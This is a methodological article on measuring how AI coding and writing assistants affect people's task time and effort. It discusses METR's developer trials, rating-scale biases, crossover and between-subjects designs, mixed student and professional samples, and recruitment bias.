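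METR's late-2025 experiment had the right design for estimating individual effects because it randomized whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 57 developers completed more than 800 tasks, or about seven per developer in each condition. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a March 2026 blog post by TFD, fitted a random-slope model to the data. To account for differences in task length, the model included each developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI.

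A simple analysis of the whole sample gave a 6% saving, and the random-slope model gave an average saving of 7%. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%.

That 25% is less inflated than a raw maximum would be, since the model has pulled it towards the average. But one developer would still have the highest estimate even if AI had the same effect on everyone. METR's confidence interval for the average effect on the 47 newly recruited developers ran from 15% faster to 9% slower. An estimate from one developer's tasks alone would have an interval roughly seven times as wide on the log scale, so if the measured saving were 25%, the true effect could be anything from two-thirds faster to three-quarters slower. The model narrows this range by also using the other developers' data, but TFD gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell by how much.

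TFD also compared kinds of tasks. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers made these forecasts before the random assignment, so the comparison is fair in principle. However, TFD tried several approaches and chose a threshold that favoured a large difference.

Neither analysis covers the developers who declined to take part, or the tasks that developers held back, because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI may well be among those missing. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped with those about as much as with the ones it helped most in the sample, which raised the overall saving to 20%. TFD acknowledges that this can't correct for the missing data.

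### When an average is enough

A company that has to buy a tool for everyone or no one needs to know only the average effect, because the total time saved is the average multiplied by the number of people. That total is 80 minutes in both pairings of the four developers.

The pairing matters if the company can choose who gets the tool. If the developers keep their order, everyone should have it, but if the order reverses, giving it only to the two slowest would save 150 minutes instead of 80. A company can act on this only if it can tell in advance who will gain. It therefore often needs averages for groups it can recognise, such as slow and fast developers or students and professionals, which a large enough between-subjects trial can provide. Measuring individual effects is worth the extra tasks when people in the same group respond very differently. Letting developers decide for themselves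 is easier, but those in the trial by Becker and colleagues thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

An average effect near zero is especially hard to interpret without individual effects. If half of each arm finishes within the hour, AI may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have enabled half the participants to finish in time and prevented the other half from doing so. In the first case the company can drop the tool, while in the second it should find out whom the tool helps. The effect may also vary by task rather than by person. Suppose AI saves every developer 30 minutes on each new feature but adds 30 minutes to each bug fix. If developers do equal numbers of both, each person's average effect is zero, and a random-slope model will correctly show no difference between developers. Only a comparison of the two kinds of task would show when to use the tool.

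## Comparing effort when nobody has tried both conditions

Researchers can compare task times between two groups who worked in different conditions because time is measured in the same unit for everyone. Effort ratings have no common unit. When a developer rates a task 6 out of 10 for effort, the rating depends on what they compare the task with, such as yesterday's work or the worst bug they ever fixed.

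In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was on a scale from 1 (very very small) to 10 (very very large). One group rated 9 and another rated 221. On average, people gave 9 the higher rating. Presumably nobody believed that 9 is larger than 221, so Birnbaum concluded that people had compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, where it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, where it is fairly small.

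The result replicates, but this explanation of it is probably wrong. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment and found average ratings of 6.10 for the number 9 and 4.51 for 221. The order reversed when they replaced the numbered scale with a plain slider (2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221), and also when they used a scale from 1 to 1,000. On the original scale, over half of the people rating 9 had simply given the number itself as their rating, which people rating 221 could not do.

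However, Birnbaum was still right that separate groups can rank two things in the wrong order. Using the slider, people rated 9 higher than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 higher than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The leading zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests one that includes negative numbers. It is hard to predict when separate groups will produce the wrong order.

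In an AI trial, random assignment spreads strict and generous raters evenly across the two arms, but it can't equalise what people compare the task with if that depends on their condition. Suppose a task has a demand of 60 without AI and 45 with it. People rate the task 50 if it is as demanding as the work they consider typical, and add or subtract a point for each point of difference in demand. If everyone compares the task with ordinary unaided work, also at 60, the no-AI arm averages 50 and the AI arm 35. If people in the AI arm instead compare it with their usual AI-assisted work, at 45, both arms average 50 and the 15-point difference disappears. If people in the no-AI arm compare it with AI-assisted work and people in the AI arm compare it with unaided work, the averages are 65 and 35, and the difference doubles to 30 points.

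Preconceptions about a task and about workload can also bias ratings, according to Hart and Staveland, who introduced the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Someone who expects AI to make work easy may report that it did.

Published scores are a poor guide to what a rating means. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles in which participants did versions of the same multitasking exercise. Average NASA-TLX scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy version and from 45 to 77 for the hard version. Different difficulty settings explain some of that range, but a score of 50 could come from an easy task in one laboratory and a hard task in another.

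### Contrast when people try both

Having everyone work in both conditions gives them the same basis for comparison, but they rate the second condition just after experiencing the first and may exaggerate the contrast. Greenwald (1976) pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that both designs have context effects, since working in only one condition is also a context.

In *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, people did four minutes of easy multitasking, four minutes of hard multitasking and then another four easy minutes. They gave the first easy stretch an average NASA-TLX score of 56.9 and the second 51.6. The hard stretch may have made the second easy one feel lighter, but practice could have had the same effect. *In Search of Workload Context Effects Using a Compensatory Tracking Task* (Voorheis, Moroney and colleagues, 2005) reports that one 1995 study found that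 the difficulty of earlier work changed workload ratings, while three studies with flight simulation tasks did not.

Where contrast does occur, counterbalancing can't remove it. Suppose people would rate a task 60 without AI and 50 with it if it were their first task, and contrast moves each second rating by 5 points. AI work feels easier after unaided work, so its rating falls to 45. Unaided work feels harder after AI work, so its rating rises to 65. The difference between conditions is 10 points in the first period and 20 in the second, so the crossover estimate is their average, 15.

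Participants who guess what the researcher hopes to find can also exaggerate an effort saving more easily than a time saving, because they only have to change a rating on a scale rather than how fast they work.

Between-subjects ratings therefore measure how hard the work felt to people doing it one way, while within-subject ratings measure which way felt harder to people who had just tried both. An employer moving a team to an AI tool permanently should care more about how hard the work feels, because the team will gradually stop comparing it with the old way. A developer who can choose day to day whether to use AI cares more about which way feels harder. A crossover can give some evidence on both if the researcher reports the first task's ratings separately.

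### Reading code with and without an assistant

In the within-subject study by White and colleagues, 20 computer science students each read six pieces of Java code, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one piece of each length, they could question Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and varied which piece of each length came with AI.

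Students had at most four to six minutes to read each piece of code. They then answered four multiple-choice questions without the chatbot but with the code still visible. The vibrating motor described earlier measured their reaction times during both phases. After the quiz, they filled in the NASA-TLX, answered one question about how easy the task had been, and rested for a minute.

Reaction times were 12.7% longer when students read with AI than when they read without it. They were also 6.9% longer during the quiz for students who had read with AI, although no one had AI at that point. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 after reading with AI and 3.23 without. White and colleagues suggest that reading with AI left students with a weaker understanding of the code, which made the quiz more demanding.

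*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* reports no statistically significant difference on either questionnaire (p = 0.18 and p = 0.16), so despite its title, it gives no good evidence that reading with AI felt easier. By the researchers' rough calculation, the sample gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.66 standard deviations or more. In both conditions, students gave their ratings after the quiz, so each rating also covered several minutes of work without AI, which would dilute any difference in how the reading felt.

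The slower reactions during the quiz are a form of carryover. If the slowing lasted beyond the one-minute rest, it would also affect reactions on an unaided task that came next, and the study would understate the extra load from AI.

### Two tasks in four orders

Burelli and colleagues recruited 60 students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. Each student did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. One task was to program how a phone chooses a connection, and the other was to build a simple online shop. The researchers randomly assigned students to four orders:

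| Order | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone, with AI | Shop, without AI |
| 2 | Phone, without AI | Shop, with AI |
| 3 | Shop, with AI | Phone, without AI |
| 4 | Shop, without AI | Phone, with AI |

Each task appears equally often in each position and with each condition, which balances out any difference in difficulty.

The researchers derived ten bodily measures, though only the Bari students wore the wristband that recorded skin conductance and heartbeat. They also collected NASA-TLX ratings and scored the code with a rubric. Every student used the full 20 minutes and nobody's program passed the tests, so the study could not compare completion times.

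Only two of the ten measures differed between conditions, and each did so on only one of the tasks. Blink rate was higher with AI on the second task but not on the first. The theta/alpha ratio, a brain-wave measure that tends to rise with mental effort, was lower with AI on the first task but not on the second. Burelli and colleagues report a difference of −1.11 in this ratio for the full sample. However, their model uses the first task as its reference and lets the effect of AI change between tasks, so −1.11 is the effect on the first task. The other coefficients give the rest of the pattern, relative to unaided work on the first task:

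| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | −1.03 |
| With AI | −1.11 | −0.87 |
| With AI minus without | −1.11 | +0.16 |

Averaged over both tasks, the difference is about −0.5, less than half the reported figure. The ratio was high only when students began the session without AI. Students who worked unaided on the second task had just used ChatGPT, so their lower ratio could be due to carryover or to familiarity with the setup. The effect of AI did not change significantly between the tasks, but this is little evidence that it stayed the same, because the test is as weak as the carryover tests discussed earlier.

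The first task, analyzed alone, is in effect a between-subjects trial. It showed a statistically significant difference of −1.16, which is the study's cleanest evidence that AI lowered this measure of effort.

In either design, a bodily signal may also mean different things in the two conditions. Burelli and colleagues found that, early and midway through the tasks, skin conductance was related to how well students programmed when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. They therefore recommend revalidating effort measures based on skin conductance before using them for AI-assisted work.

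### What a resting baseline can recover

Within-subject designs suit bodily measures because these vary so much from person to person. In eight of Burelli's ten measures, lasting differences between students accounted for roughly 35% to 70% of the variation. AI and task order together explained at most 9%. For one of the brain-wave measures, lasting differences accounted for about 64%. If the within-person correlation for a whole task were also 0.64, a between-subjects trial would need 2/(1 − 0.64), or about 5.6, times as many people as a crossover.

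A between-subjects trial can recover some of the precision of a within-subject design by recording everyone at rest first. Suppose one developer's heart beats 55 times a minute at rest and 61 while coding, and another's beats 80 times at rest and 86 while coding. Their heart rates while coding differ by 25 beats, but both rose by 6. Subtracting each person's resting rate removes the difference between their baselines, but not differences in how strongly people react to work. If the second developer's heart rate had risen by 15, researchers couldn't tell from the baseline whether the task or the person was responsible.

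Adjusting for the baseline in a regression reduces noise more than subtracting it does. Let *r* be the correlation between resting and working values, and suppose both have the same variance across people. Subtraction leaves 2(1 − *r*) of the original variance, while regression leaves 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, subtraction leaves 40% and regression 36%. With *r* = 0.4, regression still helps a little, leaving 84%, but subtraction leaves 120%, which makes the comparison noisier than using no baseline.

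Burelli and colleagues recorded 30 seconds of rest and used it to rescale the brain and skin measurements, but large differences between students remained. The rescaling may have created some of them. For skin conductance, they divided by the standard deviation of each person's signal at rest. A rise of 0.5 units would therefore score 10 for someone with a resting standard deviation of 0.05, but 2 for someone with one of 0.25. A longer rest would make the baseline more stable. A few minutes of easy coding without AI would probably be better, because it would also capture how people react to work.

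### Making ratings comparable across arms

An anchored scale describes its points in concrete terms, such as "too demanding to hold a conversation at the same time", so that everyone rates against the same standard. With a label like "very demanding", raters have to choose their own comparison. The descriptions should be identical in both arms and not mention AI. Given the confusion over Birnbaum's scale, it makes sense to try the wording on a few people first and ask what they had in mind when they chose a number.

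A common reference task, a short baseline task that everyone also rates, lets the researcher adjust for people who rate everything high. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 13 points, about the same as in the multitasking experiment. A between-subjects trial would then need about 212 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Adjusting for a reference rating that correlates 0.5 with the main one would lower that to about 159.

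If the reference task is unaided coding that everyone does first, people in the AI arm then switch to a new way of working while the others continue as before. This brings back some of the contrast between conditions that a crossover creates. A task that nobody would use AI for, such as sorting cards by hand, avoids this problem but gives a less relevant comparison.

The researcher should also choose in advance which rating matters most. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares ratings from people who solved puzzles without AI and people who had one of two forms of AI help. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only time pressure differed significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.048), and neither form of help differed significantly from working without AI. If the six scales were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would still show a significant difference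 at the 5% level by chance 26% of the time.

Behavioural measures such as reaction times don't depend on how people use a rating scale, but using the AI tool can interfere with them. White's students could not easily press the button while typing, and they typed only when they had AI. The researchers removed the typing periods, which made up 2.6% of the observations. Keeping them would have raised the estimated slowdown from 11.2% to 13.5%. Another option is to offer everyone a second task under the same condition for a fixed payment and record how many accept, though acceptance will also depend on how much they enjoyed the work.

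### Time and effort together

People may accept slower work if it is easier, as some of METR's developers seem to have done. Suppose participants without AI average 100 minutes and an effort rating of 60, while those with AI average 110 minutes and a rating of 45. A researcher would call the tool a failure or a success depending on whether they measured only time or only effort. This tradeoff can appear only if participants decide when to stop. White and Burelli both limited the time, so neither study could have shown it.

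Researchers should time the work themselves, because a feeling of ease can distort people's sense of speed. White and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which AI did not make tasks faster, but people expected it to, apparently because the work felt less effortful.

The significance threshold and sample size should depend on how the company will decide whether to buy the tool. If a saving in either time or effort would be enough, testing both at the 5% level gives up to a 10% chance of a false positive, so each test needs a stricter threshold. If the company requires both savings, each test can stay at the 5% level, but the trial needs more people, because 80% power for each outcome gives only a 64% chance of detecting both if the two results are independent.

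As with time alone, group averages can't show who traded speed for less effort. In the example, AI may have made the task easier for half of the people in the AI arm without changing their speed, and slowed the other half without making the task easier.

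## Samples that mix students, professionals and levels of AI experience

Researchers often recruit whoever is available, so a trial of a coding assistant may include both second-year students and people who have programmed for a living for ten years. AI may help these groups by very different amounts. Suppose the average times for a task, in minutes, are:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
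| Students | 120 | 72 | −40% |
| Professionals | 60 | 57 | −5% |
| Half of each | 90 | 64.5 | −28% |

A mixed sample like this increases the variation in times within each arm, which makes a between-subjects trial less precise. One arm can also end up with more students than the other by chance. The average effect of −28% describes neither the students nor the professionals.

### An average that fits neither group

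Even the average depends on how the researcher calculates it. The ratio of the mean times is 64.5/90, a saving of 28%. Averaging the effects on the log scale gives a smaller saving:

(ln 0.60 + ln 0.95)/2 = (−0.511 − 0.051)/2 = −0.281

*e*^(−0.281) = 0.755, a saving of 24.5%

The ratio of means gives more weight to slower participants. Students account for two-thirds of the unaided working time, so their 40% saving counts twice as much as the professionals' 5%. This figure is the right one for an employer who wants to know how many hours the tool will save. The log average weights everyone equally, so it is closer to the proportional saving of a typical participant. The two figures would agree if AI saved everyone the same percentage of their time.

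Both figures also change with the share of students in the sample:

| Share of students | Ratio of mean times | Average of log effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5% | −5% |
| 20% | −17% | −13% |
| 50% | −28% | −24.5% |
| 80% | −36% | −34% |
| 100% | −40% | −40% |

Two well-run trials of the same tool on the same task could therefore report savings of 17% and 36%. The effect of AI also varies between people in real workplaces. Cruces and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 30% to 34% among new or less skilled agents and small among the most experienced. In a trial they describe with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because strong performers gained and weak performers lost.

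### Wider spread and uneven arms

Suppose log times have a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25) among students and among professionals. Without AI, students take twice as long as professionals, a gap of 0.693 on the log scale. Pooling equal numbers of students and professionals adds a quarter of the squared gap to the variance, raising it to 0.37. With AI, the gap is 0.234 and the pooled variance is 0.26. A between-subjects trial with this mixed sample would need about 126 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average log effect of −0.281. If everyone came from one group with that same effect, 99 people would be enough.

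Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 20 students and 20 professionals to two arms of 20, ignoring that distinction. If 12 professionals end up in the AI arm and 8 in the other, the average times are 63 minutes with AI and 96 without, a saving of 34%. With the reverse split, the averages are 66 and 84, a saving of 21%. About a third of random assignments would be at least this uneven. With 400 people, a 60–40 split of the professionals would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 assignments.

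The usual confidence interval already allows for uneven mixes of participants across arms, since they are part of the noise that a mixed sample adds. But a researcher who sees that 12 professionals landed in the AI arm knows which way the estimate is off and can correct it.

### Stratified randomisation and adjustment

Stratified randomisation prevents the imbalance by assigning people separately within each group. Ten students and ten professionals would go to each arm, and the trial would give −28%, apart from other noise. The analysis should also account for the groups, because otherwise the confidence interval will include the variation that stratification removed and will be too wide.

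A researcher who did not stratify can correct the imbalance afterwards by estimating the average times separately for students and professionals, then weighting them by each group's share of the sample. In the trial with 12 professionals in the AI arm, this adjustment again gives 64.5 minutes with AI and 90 without. It also removes the extra spread, so about 99 people are again enough.

Stratification works best with a few important characteristics. Two occupations, three levels of seniority and three levels of AI experience make 18 combinations, so a trial of 40 people would have only about two in each. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018), in *The Price of Using Students*, recommend sorting people by a short pretest instead. In their own studies, experience correlated with performance at only about 0.30, so it explained about 9% of the variation. They also advise against grouping experience into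 bands such as 0–2 and 3–5 years, because this discards information.

### Reweighting to the people who will use the tool

Stratification and adjustment make the arms comparable, but the average still depends on how many students the researcher recruited. Suppose a company wants to apply the results to its own staff, of whom 20% are about as experienced as the students. It can reweight the group averages:

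without AI: 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 60 = 72 minutes

with AI: 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 57 = 60 minutes

The company should reweight the times, not the percentages, which gives an expected saving of 17% of the total time. Averaging −40% and −5% with these weights gives −12%, which understates the saving because it ignores how much longer the less experienced staff take.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on part of the sample. If half the participants were students, giving them a weight of 20% would increase the variance of the log estimate by 36%. Reweighting also assumes that the professionals in the trial resemble those at the company. If all the participants were students, reweighting could not provide evidence about professionals.

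### Mixed samples in a crossover

A crossover prevents uneven arms because everyone works both with and without AI. The 40 people would average 64.5 minutes with AI and 90 without, even if 12 of the 20 who started with AI were students. The order can still matter if students gain more from practice than professionals do, so stratifying the assignment to orders is also worthwhile. The average saving still depends on the mix of students and professionals, as it does in a between-subjects design.

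Mixing groups also makes a crossover look more efficient. If the within-person correlation between two unaided tasks is 0.6 within each group, it rises to 0.73 when the researcher pools them, because students tend to be slow on both tasks and professionals fast on both. By the earlier formula, a between-subjects trial would need 7.4 times as many people as a crossover, instead of 5. Much of this increase disappears if the between-subjects trial adjusts for group. A researcher who plans a crossover with only professionals but takes the correlation from a mixed pilot will expect too much precision.

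Carryover can also differ between groups. Suppose practice on the first task saves students 12 minutes on the second if they did the first without AI, but only 4 minutes if they did it with AI. Professionals already know the material and gain nothing from practice. Students who start with AI take 72 minutes and then 116, a difference of 44. Students who start without it take 120 and then 60, a difference of 60. The crossover averages these differences and estimates that AI saves students 52 minutes, when it saves them 48. Its estimate of 3 minutes for professionals is correct. In the mixed sample, the error averages 2 minutes. The trial also overstates the difference between students' and professionals' savings.

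There is little direct evidence on whether carryover differs in this way. In the trial by Cruces and colleagues, earlier AI use raised later unaided scores by 0.10 standard deviations more among less educated than among more educated participants, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The trial by Bergh and Vassar included only first-year students, so it gives no comparison with experts.

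### How many people it takes to compare groups

A researcher with a mixed sample will probably want to test whether AI helps one group more than another. This takes far more people than measuring the average effect. In a between-subjects trial of N people, the estimated average effect has a variance of 4σ²/N. If half the people belong to each group, the estimates are:

effect in one group: 4σ²/(N/2) = 8σ²/N

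difference between the two effects: 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

The variance is four times as large, so detecting a difference between groups that is as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. The same multiples apply to a crossover, though it needs fewer people to begin with.

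*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, considers a study with 80% power to detect the average effect and calculates its power to detect a difference between groups half that size. The average effect is 2.8 times its standard error. The difference is half as large and has twice the standard error, so it is only 0.7 times its standard error, and the power is about 11%. Any statistically significant estimate would have to be at least 2.8 times the true difference.

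The example with students and professionals is an easy case because the effects of AI on the two groups differ by 0.460 on the log scale, 1.6 times the average effect. With adjustment for group, detecting the average effect takes about 99 people and detecting the difference takes about 149. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that when the difference is twice the average effect, a sample planned to detect the average effect is generally large enough to detect the difference too. With groups of equal size, the difference is twice the average when AI helps one group and does nothing for the other.

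If AI helps both groups, the sample needed to detect a difference between them quickly becomes unrealistically large. Suppose AI cuts task time by 30% for students and 20% for professionals. Detecting the average effect would take about 93 people, but detecting the difference between the groups would take about 1,760. Unequal groups require even larger samples, as *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* warns. If students made up 20% of the sample instead of half, the researcher would need 56% more people.

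Data Colada, a blog on research methods, similarly warns that if a study with 100 people found an effect, a follow-up study needs 800 to test whether the effect is 70% weaker under another condition. A company that has tested a tool on 100 students would need about 800 people to show that the tool helps professionals 70% less.

Finding a statistically significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ, but many researchers who test each group separately conclude that it does. Suppose a trial finds that AI reduces task time by 26% for students (p = 0.01) and 14% for professionals (p = 0.20), with equal standard errors on the log scale. A direct test of the difference gives p = 0.36, which is weak evidence that AI helps students more. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends testing the difference directly, and warns that subgroup analyses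 chosen after seeing the data are prone to false positives.

### Designers and product managers

Stewart and colleagues stratified their trial of Figma Make by role, with 25 designers and 25 product managers in each arm. The headline saving of about 20% gives the three tasks equal weight. Adding up the minutes gives 27%, because the third task took much longer than the others and AI saved more time on it. The results by role were:

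| Effect of AI | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Total time saved (standard error) | 7 min 30 s (3 min 49 s) | 22 min 46 s (5 min 17 s) |
| Total time saved, as a percentage | 17% | 35% |
| Time saved on the third task | 7 min 41 s | 15 min 0 s |
| Change in share finishing the third task | +2 points | +38 points |
| Average change in share finishing, all tasks | −5 points | +20 points |

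The designers' time saving is uncertain. It is barely significant in this analysis (p = 0.049), and another version of the model puts it at only about 3 minutes, with a standard error of nearly 4. On the first two tasks, neither the designers' times nor their completion rates changed significantly.

A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the roles differed significantly in minutes saved (p ≈ 0.02) but not in percentage saved (p ≈ 0.1). Product managers were slower to begin with, so the same percentage saving would have saved them more minutes. The trial gives reasonable evidence that AI saved product managers more time, but weaker evidence that it saved them a larger share of their time.

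The product managers' times are harder to compare because only completed tasks have times. On the third task, roughly 37% of them finished without AI and 75% with it, or about 9 people against 19. If those 9 were the most skilled in the group without AI, the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one. The difference in completion rates is clearer and may matter more, because it suggests that AI let some product managers finish work they could not otherwise have finished in the session.

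The effort results show the same pattern. Product managers with AI rated the tasks more than a point easier on a seven-point scale, while designers' ratings hardly changed.

AI could have been more useful to product managers because of their skill with the ordinary software, rather than their job. Only 37% of them used Figma several times a day, compared with 73% of designers. The groups also differed in AI experience. Product managers were more likely to use AI at work every day (88% against 69%), but designers used it more often for design.

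The researchers also adjusted for AI experience, which they measured in a survey after the tasks. Spending an hour with an AI tool might change how people describe their usual habits, so asking before assigning anyone to an arm is safer. In their model, people who never used AI at work took 35 minutes longer in total than people who used it a few times a week. That estimate rests on only 2% of the sample, about two people.

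### Education and a business problem

Cruces and colleagues designed their trial around the difference between less and more educated adults. They recruited 520 adults who had completed less than half of a degree or other course after high school, and 654 who had completed more than half. They scored the content and writing of each participant's email about the business problem.

| | Less educated | More educated |
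|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on score (standard deviations) | +1.24 | +0.83 |
| Average time without AI | 10.7 min | 10.4 min |
| Effect of AI on time | −0.96 min | −1.51 min |

The more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.55 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.14 with it, so AI closed three-quarters of the gap. Less educated people with AI did better than more educated people without it.

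The pattern was different for time, where AI saved the less educated group about 9% and the more educated group about 15%. The 0.55-minute difference between these savings was not statistically significant. It was less than half the average saving of about 1.3 minutes, so even 1,174 people were probably too few to detect it. The share who called the task easy or very easy rose by almost 7 percentage points in both groups.

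Researchers planning a study therefore can't assume that the group whose work improves most will also save the most time or effort. A trial that measured only time would have missed how much AI narrowed the gap between the groups. Part of the remaining gap may reflect how people used the assistant. More educated participants gave it more detailed instructions, while less educated participants were more likely to paste its text directly into their answer.

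Cruces and colleagues recruited participants outside of firms because employers select staff for particular jobs, which reduces differences in education within each firm. A trial inside one company may find that AI helps everyone about equally only because its participants are similar.

### Junior and senior developers

For software developers, the evidence on experience is thin and inconsistent. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants. Only six of the 27 that explicitly studied productivity discussed how developers' experience affected the results. Juniors generally seemed to gain more. For seniors, two papers found smaller gains, one found no significant effect, one found a decline, and one found that only experienced developers benefited.

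Trials that measured speed also produced conflicting results. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ANZ Bank in which developers with AI finished 42% faster on average, and those less proficient in Python gained most. But in the Google trial described earlier, senior engineers were faster with AI than juniors were. Different tasks could explain the conflict. Senior engineers may know exactly what to ask for when working on a large existing system, but may have little left to gain on a short exercise.

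Among Bergh and Vassar's students, the time saved with AI differed by task. On the easiest problem, students took about four minutes with or without AI. On the hardest, they took 5.9 minutes with it and 11.4 without, though the researchers did not test these differences statistically. A trial might therefore find that AI helps juniors more than seniors only because the tasks are too easy for the seniors.

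A meta-analysis can't easily separate the effect of participants' experience from the effect of the study setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of productivity. The gains did not differ significantly between students, experienced developers and mixed samples (p = 0.14), but there were too few studies to rule out a difference. The gains did differ by setting, averaging 0.73 standard deviations in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Students are more likely to take part in laboratory studies, so some of the apparent effect of setting could be an effect of experience, or the reverse.

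### Experience with AI

Experience with AI is separate from experience with programming. A student may use an assistant every day while a senior engineer has barely tried one. Among the productivity papers that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, four discussed AI experience, and most of those four found that people with more of it gained more.

Borg and colleagues asked developers, most of them professionals, to add a feature to a Java web application. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, and the estimated speedup for habitual AI users was 55.9%. But in this part of the study, the researchers gave AI to people who already used it regularly and liked it, and had everyone else work without it, rather than assigning it at random. The estimates adjust for skill in Java, but habitual users may differ from other developers in many other ways.

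Randomly assigning AI in a trial does not randomize participants' previous experience with it. If habitual users gain more, practice may have taught them to use AI well, or they may have become habitual users because AI suited their work from the start. An employer deciding whether to pay for training needs to know which explanation is right. A researcher could find out by randomly offering some participants two weeks of practice before the trial.

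### Students as stand-ins for professionals

Some researchers avoid mixing groups by recruiting only students, who cost less and are easier to find. Software engineers have argued about this practice for decades. Sjøberg and Bergersen counted 1,752 participants in experiments published in three leading journals between 2015 and 2017, and only 8% were professionals.

The labels "student" and "professional" also overlap. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a trial of ten people working with unfamiliar code, every participant was an advanced student who had also worked as a junior developer, for seven months to eight years. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) notes that a common argument for recruiting students is that they are the next generation of professionals.

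Students do not always perform worse than professionals. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 students with 42 professionals who fixed bugs in the same Java version of Pac-Man, all without AI. The students fixed 55% of their bugs on average and the professionals 28%. However, the students had four bugs to fix and the professionals had six, so the averages were about 2.2 and 1.7 bugs. The students had also just trained in bug fixing and worked without interruptions, while the researchers interrupted the professionals three times. The professionals at one of the three offices, who had only about two and a half years of experience on average, did not differ significantly from the students.

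Romano and colleagues also summarise earlier studies in which students and professionals performed similarly, particularly when both used a new technique. Davide Falessi and colleagues surveyed researchers and concluded that recruiting students is a justifiable simplification, as long as the researcher understands which part of the developer population the students represent.

Sjøberg and Bergersen object that similar performance is not enough. A tool can help unskilled people and hinder skilled ones, so the tool that does best in a trial with students may be the wrong one for industry. In one of their examples, pair programming (two people at one computer) helped junior developers but made senior developers do worse. In another, certain ways of structuring code mostly hindered students but mostly helped the most experienced professionals.

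Their objection is more important for an AI trial, because an employer wants to know how much AI changes the work of its own staff. Even if students and professionals both took 90 minutes without AI, AI could save one group half an hour and the other nothing. Similar performance without AI therefore doesn't show that students are good stand-ins for professionals. The researcher would have to compare the effect of AI in both groups, which requires the large samples calculated above.

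Student trials are still useful for checking instructions, testing the timing software and estimating how long tasks take. They are also the right trials for questions about students. But in the example, a company that relied on a student trial would expect to save 40% of its professionals' time and save only 5%.

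## Keeping the AI and no-AI groups comparable during the trial

Random assignment makes the AI and no-AI arms alike on average at the moment of assignment. After that, participants may break the rules, give up or lose track of their time more often in one arm than in the other. Some problems begin earlier, when people decide whether to take part.

### Recruitment

People who refuse to join a trial change whom its result describes, but they don't make the arms differ, because they are missing from both. Suppose 100 developers each need 100 minutes for a task without AI, and AI would save 70 of them 10 minutes and the other 30 of them 40 minutes. If those 30 refuse to join because they might be assigned to work without AI, even a perfectly run trial will show a 10% saving, although the average for all 100 is 19%.

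Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe how this happened to METR. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up to its early-2025 trial, which had found that AI slowed developers down. It recruited 57 experienced open-source developers, 10 from the earlier trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The developers listed tasks from their own work, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. They completed over 800 tasks and recorded the time each one took.

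The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had changed since early 2025.

METR's main concern was which developers had declined to take part. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It attributes most of the refusals to developers' higher expectations of AI, but the lower pay probably contributed, and the study can't separate the two effects.

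When METR surveyed the developers who joined the trial, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 40 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

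METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true benefit, but says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority. This argument depends on developers knowing roughly which tasks AI speeds up, but they misjudged AI's overall effect in the early-2025 trial. TFD's reanalysis partly supports METR's view, because AI saved more time on tasks where developers had forecast a large saving.

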